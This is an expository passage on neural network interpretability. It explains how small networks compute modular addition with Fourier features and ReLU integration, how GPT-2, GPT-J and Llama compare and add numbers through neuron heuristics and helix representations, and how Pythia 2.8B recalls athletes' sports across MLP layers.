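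One can do modular addition by rotation, as on a clock face. If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are equally spaced around a circle, adding b means moving b steps along it. The network's embedding does something similar, representing a by cos(ka) and sin(ka), where k = 2πj/p and the frequency j is a whole number. The numbers go around the circle j times. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

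The logit for an answer c is approximately a weighted sum, over the five frequencies, of

cos(k(a + b − c))

When c is the right answer, k(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With p = 59 and j = 1, the answer next to the right one still gets cos(6.1°) = 0.994. Several frequencies together separate them much better, because an answer close to the right one at one frequency is usually far from it at another. With frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 and equal weights, the right answer gets 4 and no wrong answer gets more than 1.9.

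This formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues used it in place of the real logits, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The weights from the neurons to the logits lie almost entirely in the span of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (4.73).

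To see what remains for the MLP layer, expand the cosine:

cos(k(a + b − c)) = cos(k(a + b))·cos(kc) + sin(k(a + b))·sin(kc)

The factors cos(kc) and sin(kc) are fixed numbers for each answer, so the output weights can supply them. The other two factors depend on the input, and they contain products:

cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka)·cos(kb) − sin(ka)·sin(kb)

A linear map cannot multiply cos(ka) by cos(kb). Nanda and colleagues showed that the products are present after the nonlinearity: weighted sums of the activations match cos(k(a + b)) and sin(k(a + b)) with more than 90% of the variance explained. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. But they did not explain how a layer of ReLUs turns its inputs into these products.

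### The sum as an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for a slightly simpler network. It has 512 ReLU neurons and p = 59, and its attention is fixed at ½ for every token instead of learned. So before the MLP layer, the network can only average the two points on the circle. The average is

cos(k(a − b)/2) · (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2))

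The second factor is a point at half the angle that the output needs. The MLP layer therefore has to double the angle.

Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency, for its input and its output alike. Write s = k(a + b)/2 and t = kc. Apart from scale factors, a neuron i of frequency k has

- pre-activation: cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(s + φ_i)
- output weight for answer c: cos(t + 2φ_i)

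The angle φ_i is the neuron's phase. Neurons at the same frequency differ mainly in phase, and the output weights contain twice this angle. For frequency 12, the measured output phases matched twice the input phases with an R² above 0.99, and the phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle.

The factor cos(k(a − b)/2) is the same for all these neurons. If it is positive, it only scales the total, because ReLU(r·z) = r·ReLU(z) for positive r. A negative factor has the same effect as shifting every phase by π, and cos(t + 2φ) does not change under that shift. So the factor can wait, and the contribution of one frequency to the logit of c becomes

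Σ_i w_i · ReLU(cos(s + φ_i)) · cos(t + 2φ_i) ≈ ∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ

with φ running from 0 to 2π. A sum of this form is how one estimates an integral numerically. Each neuron supplies a rectangle under the curve, with w_i as its width and the other two factors as its height.

The integral has an exact value. ReLU cuts off the negative half of the cosine wave, and the result is a sum of waves:

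ReLU(cos u) = 1/π + ½·cos u + (2/3π)·cos 2u − (2/15π)·cos 4u + …

Put u = s + φ and multiply each wave by cos(t + 2φ). Over a full turn of φ, the product of two waves of different frequency averages out to zero. The constant, the wave cos u and the wave cos 4u therefore all disappear. Only cos 2u has the same frequency as cos(t + 2φ), and for it

∫ cos(2s + 2φ) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = π · cos(2s − t)

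Multiplying by its coefficient 2/3π gives

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(2s − t) = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

This is exactly the term that the logit needs. With a linear activation, the first factor would be the wave cos u alone and the integral would be zero. What ReLU contributes is the wave at twice the frequency, the second harmonic. (This is another way to get a product out of a sum of neurons, as the three GELU neurons do with the curvature near zero.)

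An experiment with other activation functions fits this explanation well. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network without attention on addition mod 23, then replaced its ReLU at test time without changing the weights.

| Function used instead of ReLU | Does cos u gain a second harmonic? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| absolute value of x | yes | 100% |
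| x² | yes | 100% |
| x | no | 4.1% |
| x³ | no | 3.6% |

Random guessing would give 4.3%. The network fails completely with the cube, although the cube is as nonlinear as the square. The expansion cos³u = ¾·cos u + ¼·cos 3u has no cos 2u term.

### A check with sixteen neurons

For example, if p = 59, the frequency is 1, a = 40 and b = 30, the right answer is 11. If sixteen neurons have the phases 0°, 22.5°, 45° and so on, eight of them have a negative pre-activation and are off. The table lists the other eight, again without the common factor, and their contributions to the right answer and to the wrong answer 40, which is almost opposite 11 on the circle.

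| Phase | Activation | Contribution to 11 | Contribution to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.5° | 0.19 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| 90° | 0.55 | −0.21 | 0.24 |
| 112.5° | 0.83 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| 135° | 0.98 | 0.90 | −0.88 |
| 157.5° | 0.98 | 0.91 | −0.93 |
| 180° | 0.83 | 0.32 | −0.36 |
| 202.5° | 0.56 | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| 225° | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| Total | | 1.66 | −1.66 |

Each rectangle has width 2π/16 = 0.393, so the estimates are 0.653 and −0.652, compared with exact integrals of 0.667 and −0.666. With sixteen neurons, the error is about 2% here and within 4% for any other input. With a linear activation, all sixteen neurons would contribute and their total would be exactly zero.

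### Why one neuron doesn't reveal the algorithm

Each of these neurons is active when the average of the two points lies on one side of a certain line through the centre of the circle. This simple description is complete and accurate, but it includes nothing about addition or remainders.

A neuron's output is no more informative, because it is always the same pattern of logits, scaled by the neuron's activation. The neuron with phase 180° raises the logits of answers near 0 the most, whatever a and b are. In the example, the two most active neurons have phases of 135° and 157.5°. One neuron's pattern peaks around 15 and the other's around 7. The peak at 11 appears only in the sum of the neurons' patterns.

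He and colleagues express this as a formula for the case where the activation function is x². One neuron's contribution to answer c is then proportional to

cos(k(a + b − c)) + 2·cos(kc + 2φ) + cos(k(a + b + c) + 4φ)

multiplied by the square of the common factor. The wanted term comes first and does not depend on the phase. The middle term is twice as large and has nothing to do with the input. When neurons with evenly spread phases are added, the two unwanted terms cancel and the wanted one accumulates. He and colleagues compare this to majority voting.

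Ablating a single neuron would reveal little. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied, the phases at frequency 12 are 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons at that frequency. Removing one removes one thin rectangle from the estimate, so a researcher would see a small drop in some logits and could easily conclude that the neuron hardly matters.

### How well the account holds up

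Yip and colleagues compared the sum over the real neurons with the exact integral for every possible input. The error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size.

They also wanted a test that would be hard to pass without understanding the layer, so they asked how much they could prove about it without running it on all 3,481 pairs. Running it on every pair would describe what the layer does but not explain it. The rectangles lie under a curve whose slope is never steeper than 2. If a rectangle extends 0.03 to either side of its neuron's phase, the curve and the top of the rectangle can therefore enclose an area of at most 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018. Adding up these areas, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled, gives a single limit on the error that holds for all a, b and c. The calculation goes through the neurons only once.

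| Frequency | Measured error | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A limit below 1 is better than the trivial claim that the layer outputs zero, so the account passes this test. But the limits are at least ten times larger than the measured errors. Yip and colleagues attribute this gap to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel. Their proof also covers only the integral, and they leave a limit for the complete logits to future work.

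To check that the result was not specific to one network, the researchers trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, except in neurons whose largest component was a constant. Those 100 networks contained 358 network-frequency pairs, and the measured errors were all below 0.1 in 82% of the pairs. By the researchers' own rough criterion, the phases were evenly spread in only 54 of the 100 networks. Integration describes most of the networks well, but a third of the 151 failed the first check, on matching frequencies.

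### What the linear half of ReLU adds

The common factor cos(k(a − b)/2) is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. In such cases that frequency hardly separates the right answer from the wrong ones, and the account so far predicts that the logits shrink. But when Yip and colleagues fitted the real logits, the formula with this factor achieved an R² of 0.86, while cos(k(a + b − c)) without it achieved 0.98.

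To find the reason, they split the activation function into two halves, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The absolute-value half behaves as predicted, with an R² of 0.99 for the formula that includes the factor. The rest must come from the linear half, which contributes nothing at a neuron's main frequency. But most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice the main one. A neuron of frequency 12, for instance, has a small component at 24. This component already has the full angle k(a + b), so it needs no doubling, and the linear half passes it on. Its contribution is proportional to

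−cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c))

When a and b are on opposite sides, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1 and the contribution favours the right answer, so it compensates exactly where the main term fails. The same pattern appeared in about 84% of the neurons across the other seeds. So even in this layer, the nonlinearity alone does not produce the output, and a description that kept only each neuron's main frequency would have missed the correction.

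### Do all networks learn the same algorithm?

Nanda and colleagues studied a network with learned attention, while Yip and colleagues used constant attention. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) had argued that this difference leads to two different algorithms. In the "clock" algorithm, the network multiplies sines and cosines to obtain a point at the full angle k(a + b). In the "pizza" algorithm, it averages the points for a and b, and the MLP layer doubles the angle. Many interpretability researchers hope that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar circuits, and two unrelated solutions to such a simple task would be evidence against that.

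The R² values above show that logits are a poor guide to which algorithm a network uses, since a network built to average its inputs produced logits closer to the clock formula. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked at the pre-activations instead. They trained hundreds of small networks on addition mod 59 and examined all neurons of one frequency as a group. In a pizza network, the group's pre-activations should depend on only two numbers, the coordinates of the averaged point. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in both the pizza networks and the networks with learned attention that were supposed to be clocks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

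This is compatible with the second-degree polynomials that Nanda and colleagues found in their neurons, because they fitted the activations after ReLU, and ReLU creates second-degree terms even if its input has none. It is harder to reconcile with the products of sines and cosines they reported in two of the four attention heads, so attention may have done some of the multiplication in their network.

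One design did look different. When a network receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, each neuron has separate phases φ and φ′ for a and b, so the pre-activations fill four dimensions. The integral still works. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with independent random phases, and with φ + φ′ as the output phase, give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. This design also avoids the weakness for opposite numbers, because the factor that caused it becomes cos(k(a − b)/2 + (φ − φ′)/2), which differs from neuron to neuron and averages out. The proof covers hand-chosen weights, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues observed that the neurons in trained networks of this design are about equally active on all inputs.

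In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim that also covers deeper networks. They compare the computation to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 has remainders of 3 and 10. In their account, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. They prove that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough to separate the right answer from the others by a clear margin, and the number of frequencies in the trained networks closely followed this growth.

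The agreement is real, but it depends partly on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their abstraction leaves out how the weights carry out each step, which is where the earlier papers disagreed. The number of frequencies also varies. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every possible frequency (all eleven for He and colleagues), while the others learn a handful. McCracken and colleagues found what triggers this change but do not know why it happens.

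A partial theory explains how the neurons come to specialize in one frequency. He and colleagues analysed training from small random weights and found that all frequencies grow in each neuron at once. The frequency that comes to dominate is usually the one that starts out strongest and with its input and output phases best aligned. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained by itself need not settle on one frequency, so single-frequency waves are a common but not a necessary result of training.

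### Why this may not work for language models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats grokking as a controlled setting, and that control is a large part of why this analysis succeeded. The network has one task and only 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check any claim about it on every one. The inputs lie on a circle, which makes sines and cosines the natural way to describe everything from the embedding to the logits. The network uses only a handful of frequencies, so nearly every neuron clearly belongs to one group.

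Replacing the sum over neurons with an integral requires an even more special property, that the neurons can be arranged along a line so that neighbours behave almost alike. Here the phase provides that order. Yip and colleagues state this as a general requirement of their method, and they hope that parts of the method will work for other MLP layers even where no exact formula exists. They also describe the work as highly labour-intensive and think it would need automated tools to be practical.

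Some language models also represent numbers with sines and cosines, so the neurons that handle arithmetic in those models may have phases. Most other neurons have no obvious equivalent of a phase. For example, the German neuron in Pythia 70M and the neurons that jointly detect "social security" respond to properties of text that have no natural circular order, and nobody has found a variable to sort these neurons by.

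## Comparing and adding numbers in GPT-2 and Llama

Language models trained on ordinary text can also compare and add numbers, and researchers have traced part of the calculation to individual neurons. Many of these neurons respond to something easy to describe, such as a result between 150 and 180, and each one raises or lowers the scores of a fixed set of answers. No single neuron is enough to identify the right answer, which scores above the others only when the neurons' contributions are added up. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to an algorithm, and nobody has fully explained how the neurons come to respond this way.

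### Which years come after 1732?

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model splits these years into two tokens, so it has to supply the last two digits, which should be above 32. The score was the total probability of later years minus that of the start year and all earlier years. It averaged 0.817 out of a possible 1 over 10,000 sentences.

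To find the components responsible, they used path patching. They took activations from a second set of sentences, whose start year ended in 01, and fed them into one connection of the model while leaving the rest unchanged. If the connection matters, a component that normally makes years after 32 more likely will instead make years after 01 more likely, and the score will fall.

In the resulting circuit, a few attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy the start year to the last position, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 turn it into a comparison. When only this circuit received the real sentence and the rest of the model received the 01 version, the score was still 0.727. When the inputs were swapped, it fell to −0.366.

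Hanna and colleagues then examined the 3,072 neurons of layer 10. Patching most of them made almost no difference. Plots of the most important ones show why none of them computes the comparison alone. Each neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of scores, as in the modular addition network, but the correct boundary moves with the start year. The fourth most important neuron raises the scores of late years whatever the start year is. The tenth lowers the scores of all years, but only for start years near the end of the century.

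The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of the comparison, and the top 100 or 200 produce a clear step just after the start year. In a made-up example of how such a step can arise, three neurons have thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, and each lowers all years up to its threshold when the start year is above it. For a start year of 50, the first two neurons are active, so they lower years up to 20 twice, years from 21 to 40 once, and later years not at all. The boundary is at 40 instead of 50, and neurons with thresholds between 40 and 50 would move it closer. An exact two-level pattern for all 97 start years in the study would need at least 97 neurons, because each neuron adds only one pattern and the 97 required patterns are linearly independent.

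This explains how the outputs combine, but it doesn't show that the comparison needs a nonlinear function. Only the start year varies in these sentences. If the 97 start years have linearly independent vectors, which is possible in 768 dimensions, a single matrix could map each vector to the right pattern of scores. Hanna and colleagues say the circuit might work as a lookup table. The circuit also activates when it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model still prefers later years, even though the war must have started before it ended.

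### Sorting neurons into rules

Addition has two varying inputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, completes prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Its tokenizer encodes each number up to 999 as a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step.

From layer 16 on, a linear probe could recover the answer from the activations at the equals sign. The researchers ranked the neurons in these 16 layers by how much patching each one changed the answer. The model could still do the arithmetic when they kept only the top 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, and fixed the others at their averages. Each of the four basic operations therefore has 3,200 important neurons, and these sets only partly overlap.

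Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activations of these gated neurons for all pairs of numbers up to 300 and found that most of the plots follow simple rules, which they call heuristics. They also multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to see which numbers' logits it raises.

| Layer and neuron | Operation | Active when | Numbers it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 9208 | addition | the result is roughly between 240 and 300 | 254, 255, 253 |
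| 31, 2919 | addition | the tens digit of the result is 6 | 164, 163, 464 |
| 29, 1647 | subtraction | the result is divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
| 30, 8806 | subtraction | the two numbers are equal | 0, 000, 006 |
| 17, 1463 | addition | the numbers added leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 | 2, 542, 792 |

In the first four rows, the output matches the condition, and Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons direct heuristics. In the last row, the two don't match. For 97 + 67, both numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and the answer ends in 4, but nine of the ten numbers that this neuron raises most end in 2. Nikankin and colleagues call neurons like this indirect because their output only makes sense as information for later layers.

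An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule. If k prompts satisfy a rule, the procedure takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and checks whether at least 60% of them satisfy it. For rules about the result, it first weights the activation by how much the neuron raises the correct answer. Broad rules pass this test more easily than narrow ones. For example, half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to parity would score about 50% on that rule. The 91% therefore includes neurons that follow their rule only loosely.

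Two ablation experiments showed that neurons' rules predict which neurons a particular sum depends on. In the first, the researchers set all neurons with a given rule to zero. Accuracy on prompts that satisfy the rule started at 95% and dropped by 29% on average, while accuracy on other prompts dropped less. In the second, they chose the neurons separately for each prompt, ablating only those whose rules its numbers and result satisfy. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating equally many neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

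### Adding up the votes for 97 + 67

The tens-digit neuron in the table raises the score of 164, the correct answer to 97 + 67, but it also raises the scores of 163 and 464. Other neurons have to separate 164 from those two. An example with four rules of the kinds that Nikankin and colleagues found shows how they could. Each rule adds one point to every number that satisfies it, though real contributions differ in size.

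| Candidate | Tens digit is 6 | Between 150 and 180 | Remainder 4 when divided by 5 | Even | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 169 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 154 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 174 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 163 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each rule fits many numbers, but only 164 fits all four, so the sum acts like an intersection even though it contains no explicit AND.

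Four rules would still not be enough in practice, because sixteen other numbers below 1,000 get three votes each. If each vote added 2 to the logit, 164 would be about seven times as likely as any one of these numbers but would still get less than a third of the total probability. Each additional rule that excludes some of these numbers increases 164's lead over them, which may be why the model uses so many neurons.

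The size of each neuron's contribution also matters. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama 3 8B gets right with 50 that it gets wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but a slightly smaller total contribution to the correct answer's logit.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the same task very differently. They studied GPT-J (an older model with 6 billion parameters), Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the residual stream represents a number a by nine functions: a itself, and

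cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The waves go around a circle and the linear term moves steadily along, so they call the shape a generalized helix.

To check that GPT-J uses this representation, they took a prompt with a different first number, replaced the activations at that number with the fitted helix for a, and measured how much the logit of the answer a + b rose. The helix raised it by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a fit that used powers of a instead of waves.

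It is not obvious why a model would need waves for ordinary addition. If s = a + b is available as a position on a line, output weights and biases can give each candidate c the score

2cs − c² = s² − (c − s)²

which is highest at c = s. This takes no nonlinear function at all, but the position has to be very precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers along it. The fit was excellent (R² = 0.997), yet for answers below 100 this gave the right result less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the model itself. The waves repeat over short distances, so they can separate neighbouring numbers much better.

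Suppose, for example, that each of the four waves contributes cos(2π(c − 164)/T) to the score of candidate c. The right answer gets 4, 163 gets 1.12, and 169 gets −0.05. But 154 and 174 get 3.81, because three of the four waves cannot distinguish numbers that are 10 apart. This fits GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too high by exactly 10. (The waves cannot separate 164 from 64 at all, so the model needs the linear term or a longer wave for that.)

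GPT-J seems to add in two stages. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn waves of a and b into waves of a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn these into scores for the answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, after the one proposed for modular addition. Their evidence shows that waves of a + b appear, but not that the model gets them by multiplying sines and cosines. They say they could not isolate this step and mention the numerical integration found in small networks as another possibility.

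They also tested the account on individual neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in total, are enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the others stay at their averages. They modelled the pre-activation of each one as

Σ_t [c_t·t + Σ_T c_(T,t) · cos(2π(t − d_(T,t))/T)]

where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T for the four periods. That is 27 fitted numbers per neuron. With these formulas in place of the real pre-activations, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance.

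### One neuron, two descriptions

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents the heuristics and the trigonometric algorithm as opposing views. At the level of single neurons, though, they can describe the same thing. Suppose that a neuron has the pre-activation

cos(2π(s − 165)/100) − 0.59

This is positive when s is within about 15 of 65, 165 or 265. If the linear term of the helix suppresses the peaks at 65 and 265, and the nonlinear function cuts off the negative part, the neuron is active for results between about 150 and 180. The same neuron can therefore be described as a wave with period 100, based on its pre-activation, or as a range rule, based on its activation. Similarly, cos(2π(s − 4)/5) − 0.5 is positive only for whole numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so cutting off the negative part turns this wave into a remainder rule.

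Some evidence for this picture comes from Llama. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines questions about clock times, such as what time it is four hours after 18:00. Six of the neurons it identifies have a simple periodic response with period 5, and each writes a fixed direction in the plane that represents this period-5 wave. Their summed output points at an angle that roughly matches the answer modulo 5, so it represents the result on a circle, much as in the small modular addition networks.

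*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers a third reading, based on decimal digits. It suggests that a neuron for remainders modulo 5 may belong to a circuit for the units digit, and one for results between 200 and 290 to a circuit for higher digits. The evidence is a small, qualitative look at neurons in Llama 3 8B. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports neurons for the units and tens digits of a sum, in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

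The two main accounts differ on whether the parts form a coherent procedure. Nikankin and colleagues describe a "bag" of separate rules that the model learns gradually during training, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an ordered computation with an intermediate result. Part of the disagreement may arise because the first group worked mainly on Llama 3 8B and the second mainly on GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that waves of a + b explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and they think it likely that the Llama model uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its neurons are gated.

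*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when models learn addition from scratch and each answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the choice of optimizer influences which representation the model develops. When answers span several tokens, the model must compute a sum modulo 1,000 for each token, and it develops circular representations.

The figures of 91% and 75% don't show which account explains more, because they measure different things. The first is the share of neurons that received a label, and the second is how much of the model's performance remains when formulas replace the real inputs to the neurons. Replacement is the stronger test, since a label can be correct and still leave out much of what a neuron does. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons but did not replace them with their rules, so it is unclear how well the rules alone would add numbers. The formulas,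 however, give only the pre-activations, and the model still applies its own nonlinear function and output weights. Both figures also cover only the most important 1% or so of the neurons.

### Equations, word problems and code

If the rules apply to arithmetic itself, the same neurons should rank highly however the problem is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests this in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B by posing the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code, and ranking the neurons separately for each format.

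The three rankings overlapped most when they contained only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests a shared core. For addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B, the neurons common to lists of 100 to 500 per layer were enough to recover almost all performance. The experiment left the attention heads and all earlier layers intact, so the result applies only to the late MLP layers.

They then looked for calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

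Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from its activations. The repair is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because many of these neurons respond to the result, so activations from a successful run already contain the right answer. The experiment shows that the late layers can use this answer in either format, but not that the model calculates it the same way in both.

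The neurons' labels are less consistent across formats than the neurons themselves. Only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons in Llama 3 8B belong to exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, and the average for the four operations is 30.6%. But a neuron can belong to several families, and its sets of families in two formats have an average overlap of 0.75, where 1 means identical sets. So a description of a neuron based on equations doesn't always apply when the same neuron takes part in a word problem.

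### Where the triggers come from

These combinations are readable because a direct heuristic neuron's trigger and direct effect are both simple to describe. The trigger is a condition on at most two numbers, so a researcher can plot it completely. The direct effect is a fixed list of increases and decreases in the scores, so researchers can add the contributions of many neurons. The conditions also refer to the answer itself, so a neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps identify 164 even without other neurons. A neuron in the modular addition network instead raises the scores of a pattern of answers, which usually peaks at an answer other than the correct one.

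But a neuron can respond to a trigger such as "the result is between 150 and 180" only after the model has combined the two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues traced the inputs part of the way through Llama 3 8B. Neurons in the first MLP layer respond to properties of a single number, such as being above 100 or ending in 8. One attention head then copies the first number to the last position, and another copies the second. Somewhere in the following layers, the model turns the properties of the two numbers into properties of their sum, the same step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J.

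The triggers in GPT-2's year comparison are no better understood. Hanna and colleagues found that the inputs to the late MLP layers arrange the start years in order, which would be a natural basis for thresholds, but ablating the dimensions that show this order barely changed the model's performance. Even removing all linearly readable information about the start year from the attention heads' output lowered the score only from 0.817 to 0.647.

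## Athletes and their sports in Pythia 2.8B: facts spread over many neurons

The arithmetic neurons follow rules because arithmetic does, but most facts about people follow no rule. Nothing in the names "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" indicates that both men played basketball, so a language model has to memorize each case. Researchers at Google DeepMind traced this kind of recall to five MLP layers of Pythia 2.8B, but they could not explain how the neurons carry it out. Theorists have shown how a layer could compute many more combinations of features than it has neurons, but nobody knows whether trained models store facts this way.

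### One neuron per fact?

The idea that an MLP layer works like a memory goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They compared the layer with an older design called a neural memory:

neural memory: softmax(x·Kᵀ)·V

MLP layer: f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Each row of K is a key and each row of V is a value. The neural memory compares the input x with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The MLP layer computes its weights with an elementwise function f instead, so they need not add up to 1 and many neurons can be strongly active at once. The layer has as many memories as neurons. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects one or more patterns in the text, and that its value represents which tokens tend to follow.

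The simplest prediction is that each fact has its own neuron. For example, one neuron would have a key that matches "Michael Jordan" and a value that raises the score of "basketball". Such a layer would be easy to read, because a researcher could list its facts neuron by neuron, but it would use neurons inefficiently. In the Google DeepMind study *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) guess that a model like GPT-3 knows more facts than it has neurons. If so, some neurons must help store more than one fact, which the phrase "set of patterns" in the conjecture allows.

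The memory view is still popular. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the MLP layer as a module for retrieving knowledge and claims that its individual memories are almost as readable as sparse autoencoder features. But a list of readable memories does not explain how the model finds the right sport for a given name.

### From the whole model to five layers

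Each prompt in *Fact Finding* gave one example about golf, then a line of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Google DeepMind used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, and kept only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The threshold was meant to exclude lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among the three sports would get about 333 of 1,000 unknown athletes right.

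The team first worked backwards from the answer. A few attention heads in the middle and late layers copy the sport from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. The most important is head 20 in layer 16. The researchers combined this head's weights with the unembedding vectors for the three sports to get a linear probe that needed no training. When this probe replaced everything from layer 16 on, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The probe was already about 90% accurate at identifying the sport when applied at layer 6.

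The text before the name hardly mattered, and neither did the attention layers from layer 2 on. With both removed, the probe still reached 85% accuracy at layer 6, and up to 94% when the researchers included more layers. For two-token names, they could reduce the first two layers to adding one vector for the first name and one for the last name. The five remaining MLP layers, 2 to 6, turn this sum into a representation from which the sport can be read with 86% accuracy. Layer 6 is a somewhat arbitrary endpoint, because accuracy rises gradually and the researchers could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15.

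These five layers explain only part of factual recall. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the correct answer. But the five layers are where the model has to combine the two names, and it cannot do this with a linear map. Their input is a sum of two vectors, so any linear score for "plays basketball" is also a sum, one part from the first name and one from the last. It follows that

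score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If both real players score above some threshold, at least one of the invented ones must too. To avoid this, the model needs something like an AND of the two names.

### Does each neuron recognize a set of names?

Google DeepMind tested two hypotheses about how the neurons do this. The first, single-step detokenization, is the direct extension of one neuron per fact. Each neuron responds to several athletes and each athlete activates several neurons. For example, a neuron might compute

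(Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan)

The neuron would also respond to "Tim Jordan", and it would have to add facts about both real players at once. But every other neuron would respond to a different set of athletes, so only the correct facts would build up when the neurons' outputs are added together.

If this were right, the neurons would read the names directly, and the five layers would work in parallel without using one another's output. The researchers cut the connection between each pair of MLP layers by replacing the signal with its average. Performance dropped significantly, most of all when they cut connections that start at layer 2. On its own, this is weak evidence against the idea, because layer 2 might just transform each name in a fixed way that later layers rely on.

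The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, because those neurons are supposed to recognize the person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, including his college, his shirt number and the film *Space Jam*, and ablated the neurons one at a time for each fact. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The only pair with a moderate correlation was the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

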